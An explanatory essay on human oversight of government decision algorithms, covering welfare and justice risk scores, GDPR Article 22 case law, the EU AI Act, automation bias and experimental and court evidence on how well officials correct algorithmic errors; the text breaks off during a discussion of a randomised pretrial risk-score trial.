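# From Human Oversight to Socio-Technical Regulation of Government Algorithms

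## Government algorithms and the people who work with them

A government algorithm is software that makes or informs a public body's decisions about people. Some consist of fixed rules. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied one called Avola in a Dutch city. It encodes the legal conditions for welfare benefits, and caseworkers consult it when deciding whether an applicant qualifies. Others use machine learning to find which patterns in records of past cases went with an outcome, such as fraud, and then score new cases by those patterns.

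Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) applies machine learning to requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed the benefit Universal Credit. According to the legal magazine Counsel, DWP trained the model on past fraudulent claims for advances, the model gives each claimant a risk score, and staff review those who score above a threshold. In child protection, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a predictive model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016 to help decide which families to investigate for abuse or neglect. In many American courts, a judge sees a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. Public employment services also profile job seekers. In *Bridging the gap*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues work through the case of an office that wants a model to help it choose who should get a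 place on a job programme.

In each of these examples, an official sees the algorithm's output and then decides, which is called decision support. An automated decision takes effect without meaningful human involvement. Michigan's MiDAS system made automated decisions about unemployment benefits between 2013 and 2015. According to *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026), it attributed fraud to roughly forty thousand recipients.

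Agencies care which side of this line they are on. DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) says that an employee looks at all the relevant information before approving or declining a request, and calls this human decision "the ultimate safeguard". In October 2026 the department told a member of Parliament, in an answer published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. It has also said that staff will make all the decisions when a newer model, now on trial, picks existing Universal Credit claims for review, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports. Decision support can still affect people before an official decides anything, because a review takes time. DWP itself analyses whether its checks delay advances to honest claimants.

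### Rules and discretion

Public bodies use algorithms partly because they hope for more accurate decisions, and partly for consistency, since software applies the same rule to every file no matter who is on duty. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research in which algorithms made policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants did. But he also cites a series of systems in courts, schools, policing and welfare that had high error rates, and others that were biased against women, minorities and people on low incomes.

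The other motive is saving money. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, estimates in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* that the Advances model has saved £4.4 million since May 2022. That sum is hard to put in proportion because DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* gives a wide range for fraud and error, from nothing to £60 million, among the 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion paid in 2024–25. DWP also reports that the model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random sample. The department calculates this by comparing employees' decisions on flagged requests with their decisions on randomly chosen ones, so the figure reflects the staff's judgement as well as the model's quality.

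People want more from government than consistency, which weakens the case for full automation. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky explained why in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers, judges and others who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, the lawful freedom to fit a decision to the circumstances of the case. He called them street-level bureaucrats and argued that their daily decisions add up to the policy that citizens experience.

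Lipsky thought it very difficult to take discretion out of such jobs. Many situations are too complicated for written instructions; police officers, for example, cannot carry a manual for every hostile encounter. Other tasks require workers to respond to the individual. A uniform sentence for each offence might reduce inequity between defendants, but people also want courts to consider the particular circumstances. Adding rules does not reliably remove discretion either. Welfare regulations were already so long, and changed so often, that staff could follow only the basic ones. Lipsky added that discretion is politically useful because it lets clients believe that the worker they deal with can help them, and this belief supports the legitimacy of the welfare state.

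An official must treat everyone alike and also respond to each case, and the more she does of one, the less she can do of the other. Green uses Lipsky's term for this, the "essential paradox". Lipsky saw reformers alternate between the two aims, limiting discretion at some times and restoring it at others.

Lipsky recognised that officials can misuse discretion. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority tried to integrate its housing projects by race by requiring staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Employees who wanted to keep helping their traditional clients, elderly poor white people, told them how to qualify as emergencies and dealt with other applications routinely or mislaid them, and the plan failed. Lipsky also found that heavy caseloads push even well-meaning officials into shortcuts and stereotypes. Anyone who compares an algorithm with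 a human decision-maker should therefore picture an overworked official rather than an ideal one.

Software reduces the discretion of front-line staff, but it also moves some of it to the people who design the system. Dedyaev, drawing on work by the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, notes that designers settle in advance questions that staff used to settle case by case. A caseworker could once soften a rule for one family, but softening a rule written into code means redesigning the system. Where the algorithm only recommends, the official can still override it by departing from the recommendation. Pokharel (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, treats overrides as a budget that officials draw on over a fixed period, and finds that they override most on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. If that pattern is general, a person's chance of an individual judgement depends partly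 on when their case is handled.

Human oversight is supposed to resolve the paradox. It means that a person reviews an algorithm's output in an individual case and has the power to change the result, an arrangement also called a "human in the loop". The algorithm is meant to provide accuracy and consistency, and the official is meant to catch its errors and consider whatever is unusual about the case. Green describes the hope as getting the "best of both worlds", and many laws now rely on it. But the combination does better than the algorithm alone only if officials override it in the right cases, since an official who always agrees with the algorithm adds nothing and every override gives up some consistency.

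### What "socio-technical" means

Whether officials manage that depends on more than their own ability. The term for this wider view, "socio-technical", comes from research on coal mining. Eric Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, dates the idea to 1949, when he worked at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London. Britain had just nationalised its mines and was mechanising them, but productivity was not keeping pace with mechanisation, absenteeism averaged 20 per cent, and men were leaving for factory jobs. Labour disputes were frequent even though conditions of employment had improved. Mechanised "longwall" mining had broken up small teams that used to see a whole cycle through, and had given each man a single task under close supervision.

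Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Institute, returned to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found men on a new seam, the Haighmoor, working in small groups, swapping roles and shifts, and largely supervising themselves. Output was high and accidents were few. Later, in the Durham coalfield, the researchers compared two coal faces that had the same conditions, equipment and type of personnel but organised the work differently. The self-managing face produced 25 per cent more at lower cost, with half the accidents, sickness and absence. Trist was a founder and advocate of this school, and the 25 per cent comes from a single comparison. But the machinery cannot account for the difference, because it was the same on both faces.

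Trist concluded that a workplace is a socio-technical system made up of people and equipment, and that its results depend on how well the two fit each other. Extending this idea from a mine to a welfare office is a large step, because coal can be weighed but people disagree about what a good welfare decision is.

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) took that step for machine learning. Computer scientists work by abstraction, describing a program by its inputs and outputs and leaving out its surroundings. Researchers had begun to measure fairness in the same way, as a property of the program. Selbst and colleagues called this a category error, because fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as criminal justice, not of the tools used within them.

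Selbst and colleagues use the pretrial risk score as their main example. Suppose a vendor guarantees that, at certain thresholds, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. The guarantee depends on judges following the score. Judges follow it only sometimes, and they may depart from it more often for some defendants than for others, in which case the guarantee may no longer hold. The outcome that matters to the defendant is release, bail or detention, and the score only informs that decision. Selbst and colleagues call the failure to model the whole system over which fairness is supposed to hold the "framing trap".

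They describe four more traps. In the portability trap, designers move a tool that suited one setting into another where it misleads, which can happen even between court districts. The formalism trap is the belief that a formula can capture fairness. When journalists at ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a risk score for American courts, had unequal error rates across racial groups, its makers replied that it was equally accurate for each group. No one can choose between those two definitions of fairness by mathematics alone. The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a tool changes the institution around it. For example, once judges have a score for dangerousness, they may give dangerousness more weight in sentencing than rehabilitation, which has no score. In the solutionism trap, people start from a piece of technology and may never ask whether the problem called for one.

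Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can model everything, and that describing every person and thing around a tool would lose the benefits of abstraction. They propose that analysts study at least one technical and one social element together, such as the score and the judge, and state what they have left out.

### One flag, from data to appeal

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency pays a monthly supplement to people on low wages. A model flags claims that may be fraudulent, and staff review every flag.

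The claimant works part-time for two shops. One of them reports her June wages late, so the agency's data for July contain two months' pay and put her over the income limit. The model's designers trained it on earlier claims that investigators had marked as fraud. Those investigators had mostly chosen to check people with several employers, so the records include many frauds of that kind and few of any other. The model gives the claim a score of 82 out of 100. A manager set the threshold at 80 because the review team can handle about 200 claims a week.

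A caseworker opens a claimant's file and sees her July income and the words "high risk", with no reason for the score. The payslips are in another database and he has thirty files to clear that day, so he suspends the payment. The agency writes to the claimant that her earnings do not match its records, but does not mention the model or the month, so she cannot tell which document would settle the matter. She appeals, and eleven weeks later an appeals officer reads the payslips and restores the money. Nobody corrects the data the model will next learn from, which still label the claim as fraud.

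It would be hard to name one faulty part. The model worked as designed and might well have scored highly in a test against the agency's past records. The late wage report caused harm only in combination with biased records, a threshold based on staffing, a caseworker short of time and a vague letter.

As an example of the point about fairness, suppose the same agency's model flags 40 of every 1,000 claims from native speakers and 40 of every 1,000 from immigrants, and that equal numbers in both groups have broken the rules. Judged by its flags, the software treats the groups alike. But if caseworkers clear 30 of the 40 native speakers and only 20 of the 40 immigrants, 10 native speakers and 20 immigrants lose their payments. Careful caseworkers can also make outcomes fairer by clearing the mistaken flags of a model that flags one group too often.

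Socio-technical regulation would address all of this as one decision process, which de Troya and colleagues divide into four layers. The technical layer contains the data, the model and the tests that auditors run on them. The operational layer covers the caseworker's information, time and power to override, and the organisational layer covers the agency's staffing, targets and contract with its software vendor. The institutional layer includes the law the agency acts under, the notice it must give, appeals, the courts, and access to evidence for outside auditors and the public. Regulation would also cover the decision to adopt an algorithm. Green proposes "institutional oversight" of that decision, which would require the agency to justify the algorithm with evidence and win public approval before using it.

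## The legal duty to involve a human

Many laws let public bodies use an algorithm only if a person keeps some control over the decision, but they define that control differently. For his 2022 paper, Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, and eight were official guidance. The other ten were manuals, policies and court rulings about risk scores in American criminal justice and Allegheny County's child-protection model.

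Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing. The best known is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which many other countries have imitated. Kenya's law prohibits such decisions by default, while Brazil's permits them but protects the people affected. Twelve of these laws and bills let a person ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

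Another fourteen documents emphasise the discretion of the official who receives the algorithm's output. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for instance, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. Allegheny County stresses that supervisors are free to depart from its model, and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a human to make the final decision when the impact is high.

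The remaining seven require human input to be "meaningful", because their drafters recognised that a person can be involved in name only. A 2020 Washington State law requires "meaningful human review" when government bodies use facial recognition to make high-impact decisions.

These counts show the range of approaches better than they show how common each one is. Green found the documents by searching for recent legislation and reading academic articles and news, and ten of the fourteen that emphasise discretion concern the same few American tools. He included the EU's AI Act when it was still a proposal, and Britain had not yet rewritten its rules, but both newer laws still draw on the ideas he identified.

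### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. The article does not cover minor decisions or decisions in which a person takes a real part.

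An organisation may still automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Public bodies will usually have to rely on a law, because they seldom have a contract with the people they decide about, and someone who needs a benefit is hardly free to refuse. Organisations may base automated decisions on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

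When an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can at least express their point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that a national law authorising automated decisions must guarantee the same rights and require the organisation to minimise errors and prevent discrimination.

Other articles of the GDPR entitle people to know that an organisation makes automated decisions about them and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that this phrase means the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied. Rijo notes that organisations cannot refuse just by citing a trade secret, but must put that claim to the competent authority or court. This matters for government algorithms because a vendor often owns the software.

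The legal effect of human involvement therefore depends on when it happens. Article 22 applies unless an official takes a real part before the decision. When it applies, human review afterwards is one of the remedies. Green has little confidence in that remedy because the person affected has to know about the right and use it, and the harm may already have happened by the time an agency corrects the decision.

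Article 22 is worded as a right, but regulators and the Court of Justice treat it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. According to Rijo, the European Commission has tried to change that reading. In its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025), Austria's data protection authority expected negotiations on the Commission's proposed GDPR amendments to take at least two to three years.

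### When a score counts as the decision

The word "solely" seems to let organisations avoid Article 22 if one calculates a score by machine and an employee of another acts on it. The Court of Justice considered such an arrangement on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends it to banks. The bank decides whether to lend, but according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

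*Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), a decision of Austria's highest administrative court (the Verwaltungsgerichtshof), reproduces the European judges' reasoning at length. They interpreted "decision" broadly, to include the calculation of a probability. SCHUFA produced the score by automated profiling, and the score significantly affected the applicant because the bank "draws strongly" on it. The score was therefore itself an automated decision, and Article 22 applied to SCHUFA.

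The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to the applicant, since it would have made no decision. The bank would generally be unable to explain it either, because it does not have the information.

Austria's courts soon had to apply this reasoning to a government algorithm. The public employment service, AMS, had developed a model called AMAS that estimated each job seeker's chances of finding work. Its inputs included age, gender, education, health impairments, care responsibilities and employment history (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025, *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*). AMAS sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects. AMS planned to concentrate on the middle group, where it expected its help to make the most difference. An adviser would have the final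 say on each person's group.

Austria's data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020. AMS then had to delete all the data, according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*. In December, the Federal Administrative Court annulled the authority's decision. The court reasoned that Article 22 did not apply because AMAS only informed advisers, who made the final decisions.

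On 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the lower court's ruling. It noted that the bank had also made the final decision in the SCHUFA case, so an adviser's power to make the final decision could not by itself take the score outside Article 22. The lower court had found that training and instructions would keep advisers from accepting the result unquestioningly. The higher court answered that this might show the grouping did not depend exclusively on AMAS, but the score could still have been decisive.

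In this ruling, the court sent the case back because the lower court had not established what else advisers would consider, or how much it would count. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco go further than the court when they present the ruling as a finding that AMAS did make automated decisions.

After SCHUFA, the test is how strongly the official's action follows from the score, but the judgment sets no percentage. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly meets the test. It is harder to say whether an office does when its staff depart from the score a quarter of the time. The person affected also has trouble proving how much the score mattered, because only the organisation knows how its employees use it.

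The LG Bayreuth, a regional court in Bavaria, eased that problem for credit scores in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). When a business pays for an agency's scores, the court presumes that they decisively influence its decisions unless someone proves otherwise. A public body that buys risk scores from a vendor is in a comparable position, though the ruling does not address that situation.

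### Britain's replacement for Article 22

Britain kept the GDPR as national law after leaving the EU, but Parliament has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. The new articles reverse the default by allowing organisations to automate significant decisions as long as they provide safeguards. Tighter restrictions remain only for sensitive data.

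*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) summarises the safeguards in Article 22C. An organisation must tell people about the decision, hear what they have to say, let them challenge the result and have a human intervene if they ask. These safeguards do not apply to a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced it. The public authority remains legally responsible for such a decision, and Huq argues that the general duty to inquire in English public law still applies.

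The new law has a clear advantage over the EU text in that the statute itself rules out a token review, because Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must also consider how far profiling produced the decision. But Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so a future government could change this definition without a new act of Parliament.

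That boundary determines which protections a person has. In the hypothetical benefits case, a caseworker suspended a claimant's payment after a brief look at her file. If that was meaningful involvement, the claimant has only her ordinary right of appeal. Otherwise, the agency owes her all the safeguards in Article 22C, including information that might have led her to the late wage report. She has no way of observing what the caseworker did in the few minutes he spent on her file.

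DWP says that an employee looks at all the relevant information before deciding on a Universal Credit advance. If staff do this in practice, Article 22C does not cover those decisions.

### Oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems as products. Its human oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to withdraw them, and many systems for policing, migration control and the courts. The Act normally still applies to such a system when an official makes the final decision, so it covers much of the decision support that Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

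Article 14 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

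Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Providers must enable overseers to remain aware of it, particularly when a system supplies recommendations for human decisions. This requirement is modest, since the Act does not say how many of a system's errors a reviewer should catch or set a maximum caseload. However, an agency that gave its reviewers no time would struggle to show that it had supported them.

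The Act also does not generally require anyone to check each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can waive the second check if it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, the fields in which governments have most reason to use such software.

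These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for systems that are high-risk because of their use, which would include most government algorithms. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

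Even so, Article 14 has some influence. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft on automated decisions under the GDPR, cites it as clarifying the purpose of human involvement.

### Telling a real review from a nominal one

The easiest way for an agency to avoid the strictest rules on automated decisions is to have an employee approve whatever the software produces. Green argues that the wording of laws like Article 22 encourages this, because any nominal human role seems to satisfy it. He adds that restrictions on "solely" automated decisions don't cover many of the cases that cause public protest, because officials already make the final decision in criminal justice and child protection.

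In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to companies' greenwashing claims. The phrase reassures people without telling them what the human does, and laws that exempt decisions with a human role reward organisations for using it. Wilson and colleagues overstate the legal consequence when they suggest that people affected by such decisions have no GDPR protection. These people lose the protection of Article 22 and the specific right to learn the logic behind an automated decision, but they keep other protections, such as the general right to see their own data and the rules on lawful processing.

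Regulators have tried to prevent evasion by defining what a reviewer must do. In 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection authorities, required oversight to be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". In 2020 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office wrote that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it.

Green found no precise definition of "meaningful" in any of the seven documents that use it, but he drew three common elements from them. Reviewers must have the competence and authority to override the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves instead of depending on the recommendation. The hypothetical caseworker had the authority to continue the payment, but he saw no explanation for the score and never opened the payslips, so his review would probably fail on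 the other two elements.

The Dutch data protection authority has addressed the organisation around the reviewer in more detail. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention* lists the draft guidance's chapters as human factors, technology and design, process, and governance. The authority published the final guidance in July 2025. Under it, reviewers must consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A reviewer who sees only those inputs can do little more than repeat the algorithm's calculation. The requirement is also useful because it gives inspectors something specific to check.

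The Federal Administrative Court applied similar criteria in the AMAS case when it ruled on 1 September 2025, for the second time, that the model was lawful. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) attributes the ruling to the fact that advisers kept full authority over the decision. The court examined their role in more detail than it had the first time. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that AMS had trained advisers to assess job prospects independently and had authorised them to correct the model's values. Advisers would also always interview the job seeker before making the assessment.

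The interview is probably the strongest of these facts, since it can tell an adviser things that are not in the data. Training, authority and an interview make a good review possible, but an adviser who has all three may still follow the score every time. AMS has abandoned the project, so nobody will find out how often its advisers would have corrected AMAS in daily use.

The largest recent penalty under Article 22 did not require such a judgement. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. The French authority, CNIL, cooperated on the case and explains the decision in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber's software suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently. Drivers could not earn money through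 Uber while their accounts were blocked. Uber is a private company, but Article 22 also applies to public bodies.

The complaints came from 171 French drivers and concerned the years 2018 to 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has stopped the practice but has appealed the fine.

The size of the fine shows that ignoring Article 22 can be expensive. It is less informative about nominal review, because the Dutch authority based its finding on the "complete absence of human intervention". If an Uber employee had approved each deactivation after a few seconds' glance, the authority would have had to decide whether that involvement was meaningful.

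## How well officials correct an algorithm's mistakes

Even a review that counts as meaningful in law can make decisions worse. Reviewers who correct some of an algorithm's errors will also change some results that were right, so review improves decisions only if the corrections outweigh the new errors.

Suppose that an algorithm gives the wrong result in a share *e* of cases. Reviewers correct a share *d* of those errors, but they also spoil a share *f* of the correct results. The final error rate adds the errors they missed to the errors they introduced:

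e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review lowers the error rate only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f.

Reviewers can correct half of an algorithm's errors and still raise the overall error rate if they also change enough correct results. In an invented example, an algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. Reviewers correct 50 of those errors but wrongly change 72 of the 900 correct results (8 per cent), which leaves 122 errors. Review has raised the error rate from 10 per cent to 12.2 per cent.

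When a decision has only two possible results, such as paying a benefit or suspending it, the condition means that more than half of all overrides must be right. In the example, 50 are right and 72 are wrong. Officials who overrode at random would fail this test if the algorithm was right more than half the time. The test also gets harder as algorithms improve. If the algorithm is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, reviewers who catch half of its errors must overturn fewer than about 5.6 per cent of its correct results to pass. If it is wrong in 5 per cent, the limit falls to about 2.6 per cent.

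The formula treats all errors as equally serious, though they rarely are. It compares human review only with the algorithm on its own, but an agency also needs to know how well its officials would do without the algorithm.

Green argues that policies requiring human oversight have two flaws. The first is that people usually cannot do what the policies ask of them, as most of the research he reviewed suggests. The results are more mixed in research published since 2022 and in a few of the older studies.

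### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it (an error of commission) or to miss problems the machine fails to flag (an error of omission). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes both. For example, a doctor might order a needless invasive test because the software recommended it, or a pilot might overlook a fault because no warning light came on.

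Psychologists first documented the bias in fields such as aviation and medicine, where people use reliable automation every day. They attribute it partly to a belief that machines are superior and partly to a reluctance to do demanding mental work. Expertise does not protect people from it. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

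The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* why supervising a machine is difficult. Engineers automate a process because they think its human operators are unreliable, but then rely on the same operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching something that rarely goes wrong. They also lose the skills they would need in an emergency because they no longer practise them. A benefits officer who only sees claims that software has flagged could similarly forget what an ordinary honest claim looks like.

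People can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than the person using it. In the formula, automation bias lowers *d* and algorithm aversion raises *f*. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where someone could in principle check the answer now, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Many government risk scores are such forecasts, so officials may well ignore good advice as often as they accept bad advice.

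A third pattern is selective adherence, in which officials follow an algorithm's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. An official who does this may override the algorithm often and so look like an independent reviewer, but her overrides favour some groups over others.

### Experiments with reviewers

In two papers published in 2019, Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked laypeople to read details of real arrests and predict the risk of reoffending. Some participants also saw an algorithm's prediction. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that these participants predicted more accurately than those who didn't see the score, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. On balance, their changes to the algorithm's predictions made them less accurate. Participants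 also followed the algorithm more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

In a similar experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, also from 2019, participants changed their prediction after seeing the algorithm's advice in only 7 per cent of cases. They did not become significantly more responsive when the researchers told them how accurate the algorithm was, or paid them for correct predictions. Neither result looks like automation bias. But laboratory studies of this kind usually give people a short profile containing much the same facts as the algorithm uses, so participants have little extra information they could use to correct it.

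In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested automation bias more clearly by giving people evidence that contradicted the advice. In three Dutch studies, participants acted as school board members who had to let one of three teachers go. They saw a score for each teacher's future performance and a short written evaluation by a personnel officer. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe. Half read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

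In the second and third studies, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname for some participants and a Dutch one for others. The table shows the share of participants who followed the score and dismissed that teacher.

| Study | Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts | Moroccan surname | Dutch surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
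| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 12.3% | 8.6% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 8.3% |

None of the studies found automation bias. Citizens followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the human experts, and civil servants followed it less often. Large majorities in every group instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

The evidence for selective adherence is fairly weak. In the second study, participants of Dutch descent were more likely to follow a low score for the teacher with the Moroccan surname, but the difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test. It also came mostly from participants who thought that human experts had produced the score. Of these, 12.9 per cent dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2 per cent dismissed the Dutch teacher. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced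 the score, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 per cent. The study was too small to establish whether this difference between human and algorithmic advice is real.

The pattern reversed among civil servants, probably because of a scandal that had brought down the Dutch government a month earlier. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a risk factor to select childcare benefit claims. Employees examined the selected claims by hand, and the authority wrongly accused many families of fraud. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the algorithm's selection and the employees' investigations were discriminatory. A third of the civil servants in the study mentioned the affair when the researchers asked for an example of a government algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it had made them more alert to discrimination, though they accept that participants may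 have given the answers they thought were socially acceptable.

These studies are reassuring about blind deference only when people make a single decision with the contrary evidence beside the score. An official with a full caseload may have to search for such evidence. The studies also did not measure whether people were right to override the scores. If the scores really were 95 per cent accurate, many of the people who overrode them may have been wrong to do so.

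Police officers using live facial recognition to scan crowds in London were far more trusting. Green reports Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray's finding that officers judged matches to be correct three times as often as they really were, so at least two thirds of the matches they believed to be correct were wrong. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly incorrect, the first known case of its kind in the United States.

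The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played applicants for jobs and loans. They added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to send back to a lender. The researchers then trained two types of model to predict how applicants would do. The "generic" models could use gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models did not receive this information.

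In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 474 received recommendations from a fair model, 477 received them from a generic model, and 460 had no AI. The researchers told the two AI groups which type of model they had, and warned the generic group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The two groups followed their model equally often, so human oversight did not stop the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. Before seeing any applicants, both German and Italian participants had said that they preferred their own nationality.

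The summary of the experiment by the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment also casts doubt on how much the AI Act's emphasis on awareness can achieve, because participants knew exactly what was wrong with the generic model and it made no difference. However, the researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant performed, not for fairness, and the generic models were more accurate in testing. In later interviews and workshops, 13 volunteers put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. Such people may be able to correct a discriminatory algorithm but see no reason to.

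### Judges and risk scores

Experiments cannot show how officials behave over years of real decisions. Most of the field evidence comes from American courts.

In 2011, as a bail reform, Kentucky began requiring judges to use risk scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. A 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, summarised by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, compared decisions before and after the reform. Judges released more defendants at first, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. They were also more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that racial disparities in release grew as a result.

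Geography caused part of this apparent selective adherence. Alex Albright, an economist cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, so white defendants were more likely to come before a judge who accepted low scores. Within counties, judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. A study of individual judges' prejudices alone would have missed the differences between counties.

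In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses a defendant's age and criminal record to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond (release without a deposit). The judge saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases, so chance decided which defendants it could affect.

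*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases. When the judge did not see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30.1 per cent of cases. When the judge saw it, the decision differed in 24.5 per cent. Most of these departures were towards leniency.

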